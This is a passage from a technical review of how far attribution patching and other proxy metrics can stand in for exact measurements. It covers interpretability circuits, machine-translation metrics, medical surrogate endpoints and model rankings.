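Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to search for circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out a particular task. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, the estimated effects of connections explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a search method based on exact patching, on two of three tasks and on average.

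Kramár and colleagues examined important components that the estimate missed, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two main causes, and their method AtP\* has a fix for each:

- **Saturated attention.** If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, but a full patch may redirect the attention entirely. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two forward passes.
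- **Cancellation.** A component may affect the output directly and also through later layers, in opposite directions. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so the effects no longer cancel every time. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

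The function *M*(*a*) = 1 − e^(−*a*), which rises quickly and then levels off, reproduces both the overestimates and the misses. Patching *a* from 0 to 3 raises the output by 0.95, but the slope at 0 gives an estimate of 3. Reversing the patch lowers the output by the same amount, but the slope at 3 gives an estimated fall of only 0.15. Syed and colleagues traced their largest overestimates to curves that bend like the first case, and saturated attention resembles the second.

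Gradient estimates can have these errors and still recover circuits well, because recovery only requires the right connections to rank near the top. Doubling every estimate leaves the order unchanged, and a connection with a greatly inflated estimate still counts as correct if it belongs to the circuit. Syed and colleagues also judged success against circuits worked out largely by hand, so estimates could match those circuits without matching the exact patching scores. Kramár and colleagues found misses in a small minority of components. These misses would barely affect an average over a whole circuit, but a missed component could be the head that an evaluator is looking for.

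False alarms do less harm than missed components, because an evaluator can patch the top-ranked components exactly and discard any that don't matter. Finding every important component near the bottom of the list would require patching every component. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the low-ranked components instead, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

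### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error from the next term of the Taylor approximation:

error = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The first term is therefore the curvature of the output in the direction of the patch. If the curvature does not change too abruptly, the remainder shrinks with the cube of δ, so the first term dominates for small patches.

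Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%. This may explain why AtP\*, which fixes specific steps, had mixed results in their tests. On Pythia-410M, it reduced the typical error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. Correcting for the full curvature reduced the errors to 1.0% for heads and 11.7% for neurons.

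The Hessian is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with δ:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the software calculated it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, and differentiate the result with a second backward pass. This gives *H*δ.
3. Multiply by δ, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

The correction can overshoot if δ is large. A multi-step version divides the patch into *K* equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. This takes *K* times as much compute and reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of *K*². The table applies both versions to 1 − e^(−*a*), starting from *a* = 0.

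| | Patch to 1 | Patch to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| With one correction step | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| With five steps | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Reliability score | 0.5 | 1.5 |

One step helps with the smaller patch but makes the larger one worse and gives it the wrong sign.

### Screen, flag, fix

The last row of the table is Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate:

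*R* = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2|∇*M* · δ|)

A reliability score near 0 means the estimate is probably accurate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate itself. Zhang and Wang recommend a procedure they call "screen, flag, fix", in which the evaluator estimates all effects with attribution patching, flags components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, and corrects only those.

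A threshold of 0.3 on the score flagged 40% of 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. The score did much better in all the models without the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects. A large relative error rarely matters for components that barely affect the output.

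On one task with GPT-2, correcting only the components with reliability scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, using 28% of the compute. This probably overstates the saving, because the reliability score already contains δᵀ*H*δ, the entire one-step correction. An evaluator who has computed the score can apply that correction with no extra compute. Flagging saves compute only when the correction takes more compute than the score, as with the five-step correction or exact patching.

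Exact patching is also the right comparison for judging whether a correction is worth the extra compute. Zhang and Wang compared their method with integrated gradients applied to one attention head at a time. With 10 steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, that takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task, which they consider infeasible. Exact patching has no approximation error and needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. That is at most a twentieth of the operations, so it should take little more than one GPU-day per task.

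The same reasoning applies to their correction, which takes a forward pass and two backward passes when computed for one head at a time, more than exact patching. It saves compute only when a single calculation covers all the components. But each component's part of *H*δ then includes its interactions with every other component that changes, whereas exact patching changes one component at a time. Zhang and Wang use both versions, so an evaluator should check which one a published result refers to.

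### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Greater-Than, it completes a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. In the third task, it completes factual statements. For each combination, they averaged the error of the estimates over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table gives this error for attribution patching, with the error after the five-step correction in parentheses.

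| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% (3.0%) | 44.1% (23.3%) | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% (18.0%) | 35.7% (21.5%) | 68.7% (64.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% (2.9%) | – | 41.6% (32.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% (6.6%) | 7.4% (0.6%, one step) | 51.7% (40.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% (3.5%) | 19.5% (6.5%) | 53.2% (48.7%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% (56.9%) |

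Factual statements had the largest errors in every model tested on them. Larger models did not have consistently smaller errors, although on Greater-Than the error was six times as large for GPT-2 as for Gemma-2-2B. In one case, Pythia-410M on IOI, a single correction step raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps brought it down to 18%.

Curvature may not explain all of these errors. Integrated gradients along the path of a single patch should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but for Pythia-410M on IOI the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On factual statements, the error for the same model was 64% with 10 steps. The estimates and the reference may have differed in some other way, such as numerical precision or a detail of the setup.

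The error also depends on the kind of component. For Pythia-410M, the median error across all components was about 4% for attention heads and 45% for the residual stream, in line with Nanda's observation. For neurons, it was 35% when Zhang and Wang patched the value going into the neuron's activation function and 4% when they patched the value coming out. Kramár and colleagues note that this choice doesn't change the exact effect of patching a neuron, so an evaluator can use the output value to get the smaller error.

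Estimates with large errors in effect size can still rank attention heads relatively well. Kendall correlations between the estimated and exact rankings ranged from 0.35 (Pythia-410M on IOI) to 0.72 (Gemma-2-2B on factual statements), which means the estimates put between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads in the right order. Gemma had the highest correlation despite an error of 52% on its largest effects.

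The one-step correction changed these correlations by no more than 0.015, but it changed the ranks of some heads substantially. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised its rank to 12th. An evaluator looking at the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it without the correction.

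### What this means for comparing models

As with stand-in models, comparing models is fair only if the errors are similar in each, and the results above give little reason to expect that. Suppose the most important head has the same true effect in two models, but the estimate is 7% too low in the first and 44% too low in the second. The head in the first model will appear to have about 1.7 times the effect of the head in the second.

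Correcting the estimates can even make the comparison less fair. On IOI, correction reduced the error from 14.8% to 2.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only from 22.3% to 18.0% for Pythia-410M, which widened the gap between them from 7.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Unequal errors are also a concern when researchers use attribution patching to tell faithful models from unfaithful ones.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found an even sharper contrast between two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both models take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using synonyms, reversing directions or deleting the instruction. They then compared attribution patching with exact patching of the attention output in selected layers.

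| Model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| π0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For π0.5, the most serious errors came from edits such as changing "left" to "right". Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for these edits than for any others, but exact patching gave a negative effect. Leaving them out improved the rank correlation only slightly, so they do not explain the whole failure. The researchers used instructions and images from the same benchmark for both models and patched the same kind of component in each. The difference in results therefore probably comes from the models themselves, but the researchers did not identify which part of the design is responsible.

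An evaluator who had tested the estimate only on GR00T would have had good reason to trust it, but using it on π0.5 would have ranked that model's layers in a nearly arbitrary order. The estimate needs a separate check against exact patching for each model and type of task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses a small sample of exact results to correct the other estimates.

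### When the score and the intervention concern different outputs

A gradient score can also fail because it explains the wrong output. This is easy to overlook with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Zhang and Wang found a correlation above 0.999 between attribution patching and exact patching on IOI for such features in two layers of GPT-2.

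Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much weaker results, also with GPT-2. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a film review is positive. One was linear and the other was a neural network. They scored the features' contributions to each probe's prediction with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Then they increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the neural-network probe.

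| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the interventions. Agreement between proxies is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Here they all explained the same probe, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

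Linear approximation cannot be the main cause of the weak correlation between the scores and the size of the effect. The correlation was only 0.26 even for the linear probe, where all three methods give identical scores with no approximation error. A more likely explanation is that the scores describe the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. As with a stand-in model, what matters to the probe may not matter to GPT-2, since a feature that helps a classifier recognize a positive review does not necessarily influence the next word.

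Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, the SHAP scores identified the changed features fairly well, with a 79% chance of ranking a changed feature above an unchanged one. When they deleted the only sentiment word, that chance was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from random ranking. They suspect that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect, so a low score is poor evidence that a feature had no influence.

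Agreement on effect size was higher when the researchers changed features only at the last token, where they had computed the scores, than when they changed them throughout the sentence.

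## How to test whether a proxy preserves a ranking

An evaluator should test a proxy on the same ranking that the decision depends on, in six steps:

1. Fix the decision, such as choosing one of five models or picking 50 explanations for a person to read.
2. Choose the level of ranking that the decision needs (parts, outputs or models).
3. Write down the acceptance rule before computing any scores.
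4. Score the same items with both methods on every model in the comparison. Testing a single model cannot reveal an error that differs between models.
5. Measure agreement at the chosen level. For a ranking of models, this means averaging each model's scores first and then comparing the averages.
6. Put an uncertainty range on the agreement and apply the rule.

Evidence that a proxy scores single answers well does not show that it ranks configurations correctly. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a language model to score the faithfulness of answers from 122 configurations of a system that retrieves documents before answering. The scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings of 50 answers, fewer than one answer for every two configurations. The researchers state that this check supports the scores of single answers, not the ranking of configurations.

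### The offset condition

Suppose that model *m* has a mean reference score *R*ₘ and a mean proxy score

*P*ₘ = *a*ₘ + *bR*ₘ

where *b* is a positive slope shared by all the models and *a*ₘ is the model's own offset. If the reference ranks model 1 above model 2, the difference between their proxy scores is

*P*₁ − *P*₂ = *b*(*R*₁ − *R*₂) − (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

The proxy keeps the two models in order only if this difference is positive, which requires

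*a*₂ − *a*₁ < *b*(*R*₁ − *R*₂)

The proxy preserves the ranking of two models as long as the worse model's offset exceeds the better model's by less than *b* times the reference gap. An offset that all models share cancels out, so a proxy that scores every model too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. A larger offset for the better model exaggerates the gap but doesn't change the order. If one model has a steeper slope, *b* + *e*, the same condition applies after adding *eR*ₘ to that model's offset.

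Offsets can differ for many reasons, including gradient errors that vary by model, and close models are the most vulnerable.

### Item-level agreement and model order

The table applies the condition to two invented proxies. Models A and B have mean reference scores of 0.30 and 0.25. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across its outputs, and the slope is 1.

| | Precise proxy, unequal offsets | Noisy proxy, equal offsets |
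|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference inside each model | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Offsets of A and B | 0 and 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| Expected proxy means of A and B | 0.30 and 0.33 | 0.30 and 0.25 |
| Chance that 500 outputs per model give the right order | Almost 0% | 99% |

The precise proxy has small random errors, but it scores B too high by 0.08. This is more than the reference gap of 0.05, so the proxy wrongly ranks B ahead. More data would not correct this. With 500 outputs per model, B's false lead is already about 4.5 standard errors, so an ordinary significance test would support the wrong order.

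The noisy proxy is nearly useless for judging a single output, because its random errors are three times as large as the real differences between outputs. These errors mostly cancel over 500 outputs. With only 100 outputs, the chance of putting the models in the right order is still 86%.

This noisy proxy orders the models correctly more often than exact reference scores on 20 outputs per model, which would give the right order only 94% of the time. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) reports the same trade-off in machine translation, where some automatic metrics predicted the better of two systems more reliably than a small number of human ratings did.

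However, they found that bias caused most of the metrics' errors. BERTScore, which compares a translation's meaning with that of a human translation, disagreed with the human ratings on 10.2% of 1,324 pairs of translation systems. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this, random variation in the metric for 1.3, and noise in the human ratings for 0.3. A larger test set would have removed little of the error.

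*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports both patterns in one experiment. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The table compares three of the judges with the users' votes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Kendall correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of the nine chatbots matches the users' ranking.

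| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Haiku agreed only weakly with single votes, but its disagreements averaged out almost completely. Opus agreed with the votes only slightly less often than Haiku. However, in 8 of the 23 pairs in which users clearly preferred one chatbot, Opus did not reliably reproduce their choice with up to 100 verdicts per pair, because its verdicts favoured the other chatbot or were too evenly split. This does not make Opus a worse judge of quality, since the votes record only what users preferred.

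### Offsets in machine translation

Translation researchers have studied this problem for years because they use automatic metrics in place of expensive human ratings. They measure how well the two agree on single passages (the segment level) and on the average scores of translation systems (the system level). BLEU, an old metric that counts overlapping words, is a well-known case in which errors on single passages average out. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports correlations with human ratings above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the segment level.

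Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak documented the opposite failure in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024). They examined XCOMET, the metric that had agreed best with human ratings in a 2023 competition, on 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. Its segment-level correlation with human ratings was 0.65, which is very high for the field. But an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where 0 means no errors.

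To measure the offsets, they converted XCOMET scores to the human scale with a single curve for all the systems, then subtracted each system's actual human average. The offsets ranged from −0.82 to 2.00. The table applies the offset condition to three pairs of systems, listing the better system first. The slope is 1 because the converted scores and the human averages are on the same scale.

| Pair | Gap in human scores | Offset difference in favor of the worse system | Order under XCOMET |
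|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT and GPT4-5shot | 0.21 | 0.33 | Reversed |
| ONLINE-M and NLLB-Greedy | 1.14 | 1.47 | Reversed |
| ONLINE-W and ANVITA | 2.02 | 1.58 | Kept |

XCOMET ordered 95 of the 105 pairs correctly, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.81. But it ranked the wrong system first and put the worst system 12th out of 15.

Training can create offsets of this kind. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found that metrics are biased toward systems trained on data that the same metrics selected. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) left out systems that developers might have tuned to automatic metrics. System-level agreement with human ratings then rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for COMET-22, a likely target of such tuning, but hardly changed for BLEU. A proxy for self-consistency could be distorted in the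 same way if a developer used it to train one of the models.

The best metric can also differ between the system level and the segment level. In the same competition, GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement at the system level (0.85) but was in the 18th group at the segment level (0.49). chrF, which just counts character sequences shared with a human translation, was in the fourth group at the system level (0.79) and the second at the segment level (0.55).

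### Pooled and within-model correlation

A single correlation across all the models' pooled outputs mixes differences between models with differences between the outputs of each model, so it can be misleading about both. The table gives three invented cases, each with two models and a standard deviation of 0.10 for the reference scores within each model.

| Case | Correlation inside each model | Pooled correlation |
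|---|---|---|
| Both scores average 0.1 for one model and 0.5 for the other | 0 | 0.80 |
| The models have equal reference means, but the proxy scores one of them 0.6 higher | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| The precise proxy from the earlier example | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the first case, pooling inflates the agreement, because the proxy separates the two models but cannot rank the outputs of either. In the second, pooling hides the fact that the proxy would be excellent for flagging one model's outputs. The third is the most dangerous for comparing models, because all the item-level correlations are high but the order of the models is wrong. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) discusses the extreme form, in which an association in the whole population is reversed in its subgroups.

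To test flagging, an evaluator should calculate the correlation separately for each model. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a way to combine these correlations into one figure. The method in effect subtracts each model's mean from its scores and correlates the remainders. This removes the differences between the models' means, so the figure provides no evidence about how the models rank.

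Differences in difficulty between prompts can also inflate agreement. If some prompts get high scores with any method, the proxy and the full metric will correlate even if the proxy measures nothing about the explanation. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes a remedy called group-by-item, which correlates the scores of different systems on the same source text and then averages the correlations over all texts.

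A deliberately uninformed score can help detect unfair comparisons between metrics. Translation researchers use "sentinel" metrics that lack essential information, such as the source text or the translation. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) reports that sentinels revealed that pooling all translations, or grouping them by system, can make comparisons unfair. In Lavie and colleagues' results, a sentinel that read only the translation agreed with human ratings slightly better than COMETKiwi, an established metric that also reads the source (0.57 vs. 0.53 for systems and 0.49 vs. 0.48 for segments).

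Evaluators of explanations could use prompt length as a sentinel metric. If length alone correlates with the reference almost as well as the proxy does, the proxy's correlation may come mostly from differences between prompts.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers also use proxies when an outcome, such as survival, takes a long time to observe. They measure an earlier outcome instead, called a surrogate endpoint. Patients correspond to outputs, and treatments to models. A surrogate may predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatment is better.

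*Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. The proxy was pathological complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes. Patients who achieved it had about half the rate of later events such as recurrence or death (hazard ratio 0.48). Across trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

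*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. Patients with less dangerous tumors tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they get, just as an easy prompt may raise both scores for any model. A treatment can also affect survival in ways that bypass the surrogate. And doctors who see a poor response may prescribe stronger treatment, which weakens the link between the original treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival.

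The evidence against this surrogate is limited because it comes from only 12 trials, whose treatments differed. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* found a similarly low R² of 0.10, but the treatments within each trial had response rates within 10 percentage points of each other. A correlation is hard to detect when treatments barely differ, and the same is true for models with similar scores.

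Other surrogates have passed. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, survival without recurrence predicted overall survival in individual patients (correlation 0.90), and a treatment's effect on the first predicted its effect on the second (R² = 0.85). Buyse and colleagues estimate that using this surrogate could halve the time before researchers can analyze a trial.

A proxy that passes a test can also become less reliable later. In advanced colorectal cancer, time until the disease progressed was an almost perfect surrogate in 10 early trials (R² = 0.98) but a much weaker one in a later analysis of 22 trials (R² = 0.46), after more treatments had become available. A proxy that ranked last year's models correctly likewise needs a new test when developers change how they build or train models.

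### The limit that noise sets on correlation

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them, even if the proxy is otherwise perfect. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that does not come from random error. The correlation between repeat runs of the same score estimates it. If the errors in the two scores are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of reference)

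If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then imply a true correlation of 0.55/√0.48, or about 0.79. This correction is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation.

The reliabilities must come from the same level as the correlation, because averages are more reliable than single scores. If the true means of several models have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores of each model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.10, averages over 20 outputs have a reliability of 0.83, and averages over 500 have a reliability of 0.99. Noise can therefore often explain a low item-level correlation, but it is a poor explanation for disagreement between averages over hundreds of outputs.

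The formula fails when the two metrics share errors. If an evaluator fits LIME and estimates Shapley values from the same masked runs, an unlucky set of masks will distort both in similar ways, and the correlation between them can exceed the formula's limit. Drawing separate masks for the validation avoids this.

*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) ranked 63 candidate proxies by how strongly their sampling errors correlated with those of the reference metric. This ranking agreed fairly well with one from a separate check across halves of the data (Spearman 0.65). Shared error may therefore help in choosing between proxies, but it does not establish that the chosen proxy orders models correctly.

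### How little a few models prove

Two random rankings of *n* models are identical with probability 1/*n*!, where *n*! is the number of possible orders. They disagree on at most one pair with probability 1/(*n* − 1)!.

| Models | Chance of a full match | Chance of at most one wrong pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 1/24 |
| 6 | 1/720 | 1/120 |

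With fewer than four models, even a perfect match between rankings is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The earlier four-model example of Kendall correlation had one wrong pair and a correlation of 0.67, and one in six random rankings would do at least that well.

A proxy can also beat chance without ranking good models correctly, because most proxies with any connection to the reference will rank a very weak model below a very strong one. Suppose four good models have reference scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, the proxy reverses their order exactly, and both methods give a fifth model 0.05. The Pearson correlation across the five models is 0.98, even though the proxy ranks the worst of the four good models first. The Kendall correlation is −0.2. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outliers of this kind had often led translation researchers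 to trust metrics too much.

Nine models is still a small sample. Han and Kim's judges had Kendall correlations from 0.17 to 0.89, but all of them were within the range expected if each judge's disagreements with users were random. The gap between 0.89 and 0.67 came from only four of the 36 model pairs. Five models from one family may be even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they could share an offset that a model from another family would not have.

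### Testing flags on the worst outputs

When the purpose is to find bad explanations, precision and recall matter more than overall correlation. Precision is the share of flagged explanations that are among the worst by the reference score. Recall is the share of the worst explanations that the proxy flags. The two are equal if an evaluator flags as many explanations as there are bad ones. Flagging more usually raises recall and lowers precision.

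Suppose a proxy ranks 5,000 explanations perfectly, except that it puts the 50 worst in the middle. The Spearman correlation is still 0.985 because it depends mostly on the other 99%, but a reviewer who starts from the lowest proxy scores would read 2,475 explanations before reaching one of the 50. This could happen if the proxy responds mainly to wording and the 50 explanations are fluent and use the words of the question but have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

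Random error also makes a proxy less reliable at the extremes. If the proxy and true scores of 5,000 outputs are normally distributed and correlate at 0.90, the 50 outputs with the lowest proxy scores include only about 27 of the true worst 50. To find 45 of them, a reviewer would have to read about 200 outputs. That may be acceptable when the alternative is reading all 5,000, but the correlation alone doesn't show how many the reviewer would have to read.

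Lavie and colleagues ran a test of this kind on catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They measured success with F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. For English to Bhojpuri, where some systems produced a mixture of languages, GPT-4.1 scored 39%, Claude 4 scored 61%, and a second human rater scored 78%. GPT-4.1 was nonetheless the best rater of whole systems. The automatic raters' scores are inflated because the researchers chose each rater's threshold to give the highest F1 on the same data.

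An F1 score also needs a baseline. For English to Egyptian Arabic, many raters had an F1 of 76%, including a sentinel that did not use the translation. Flagging every translation as catastrophic would give about the same F1 if 61% of them were catastrophic.

Testing precision takes few reference scores because only the flagged outputs need them, but testing recall takes many more because the evaluator also has to look for bad explanations among the unflagged outputs. Suppose a proxy flags 50 of 5,000 outputs, and the evaluator scores a random 300 of the other 4,950 and finds none below the cut-off for a bad explanation. With 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the unflagged outputs could still be bad, which is about 50 explanations, as many as the number of outputs the proxy flagged. Sampling low proxy scores more heavily helps find bad explanations that the proxy narrowly failed to flag, but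 the evaluator still needs some reference scores from the whole range.

### Uncertainty and the acceptance rule

The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate the uncertainty in the agreement between the two methods. The evaluator resamples the items with replacement, keeps both methods' scores for every model on each item drawn, and recomputes the agreement. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms an interval. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of models. Leaving out one model or one model family at a time gives some idea of how much the result depends on which models were available.

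Researchers have to set the acceptance rule before they see the results, because afterward there are many ways to make a disappointing result pass. Han and Kim registered in advance that they would count rankings as stable if the judges' median Kendall correlation with users exceeded 0.8. The median was 0.67, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72. Without the worst judge, it would have been 0.78, so a researcher free to drop that judge and lower the threshold to 0.75 could have reported success. Han and Kim also disclosed that they had dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

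A rule based on correlation is hard to satisfy with few models. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), from the German health agency IQWiG, treats a surrogate's validity as unclear if the lower confidence limit of its correlation is below 0.85. By the standard formula for Pearson correlation, a proxy with an observed correlation of 0.95 would need about 15 models to pass that limit, and one with 0.90 would need about 86.

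A rule based on pairs of models is closer to the actual decision than one based on correlation. *PROXIMA* (2026), a study of proxy metrics in online experiments, found that getting the direction of an effect right mattered more to decision quality than the size of the correlation. Pairs with larger gaps on the reference metric should also count more. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs cause most of the inconsistency in language-model judges but have little influence on the accuracy of the overall ranking. An evaluator choosing among five models might therefore require the proxy to correctly order every pair with a reference gap above 0.05 in at least 95% of bootstrap samples.

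For new models without reference scores, the rule can set a minimum gap in the proxy score. Similarly, when a correlation is too uncertain, IQWiG can accept a surrogate if the treatment's effect on it is large enough. The minimum gap must allow for differences in offset as well as sampling error. Across 14 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues found that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points gave 80% confidence that the difference was statistically significant, but 3.0 points were needed for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference.

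If the offsets of the tested models have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two offsets has a standard deviation of *s*√2. With a slope of 1 and *s* = 0.03 estimated from five models, two models with equal reference scores would differ on the proxy by more than about 0.12 only 5% of the time. This assumes that new models' offsets resemble those of the tested ones. The evaluator can then use the proxy to rank models whose proxy scores differ by more than this, and use the reference score for closer pairs.

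## Experiments that compared rankings of models and explanations

*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of self-consistency scores so far, covering over 23,000 decisions and 116,000 explanations from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Another version of the paper, the source of the "windy" example, gives the number of explanations as 428,000. The researchers used two attribution methods that need little compute, LIME and layer integrated gradients (integrated gradients computed at one layer of the network). The two methods rank the models in opposite orders.

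### Opposite orders for the same two models

The table shows average scores on held-out test questions from ECQA and ARC-Easy (school science questions), before any extra training. Each score measures how similar the attributions for an answer and its explanation are, using either Spearman correlation or cosine similarity. The higher score in each pair is in bold.

| Dataset and method | Spearman, 8B | Spearman, 3B | Cosine, 8B | Cosine, 3B |
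|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, LIME | 0.182 | **0.225** | **0.081** | 0.015 |
| ECQA, gradients | **0.425** | 0.367 | 0.012 | **0.023** |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | 0.120 | **0.207** | **0.142** | 0.061 |
| ARC-Easy, gradients | **0.456** | 0.432 | 0.014 | **0.016** |

The smaller model ranks ahead with LIME and the larger one ranks ahead with gradients when explanations are scored by Spearman correlation. Both rankings reverse under cosine similarity. The paper presents these scores as starting points for a training experiment, so the reversal is an interpretation of its table, not a stated finding.

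Sampling error is an unlikely cause, since every gap in the table is at least about three times its combined error if the published ± values are standard errors. The LIME half of the pattern also appears on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, where the 3B model scores higher by Spearman (0.184 vs. 0.115) and the 8B model scores higher by cosine (0.161 vs. 0.083). It does not appear on CODAH, a commonsense dataset, where the 8B model scores higher on both measures, though narrowly by Spearman (0.200 vs. 0.194).

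Differences in setup may explain part of the reversal. The untrained 8B model answered 70.3% of the ECQA test questions correctly in the LIME results and 67.0% in the gradient results, so the two sets of scores are not based on exactly the same answers. The comparison also includes only two models, both from one family, so a single swap reverses the entire ranking.

There is also no reference score at this scale, because Admoni and colleagues ruled out CC-SHAP as too slow. LIME and gradients each put a different one of the two models first, so one of them would have disagreed with a Shapley reference, but the data cannot show which.

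### Why the comparison measure matters

Spearman correlation gives every token in an attribution the same weight, including the many whose influence is close to zero, while a few large values can determine cosine similarity. In the invented example below, the two measures rank two explanations of the same answer in opposite orders.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Spearman | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
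| Answer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Explanation X | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Explanation Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

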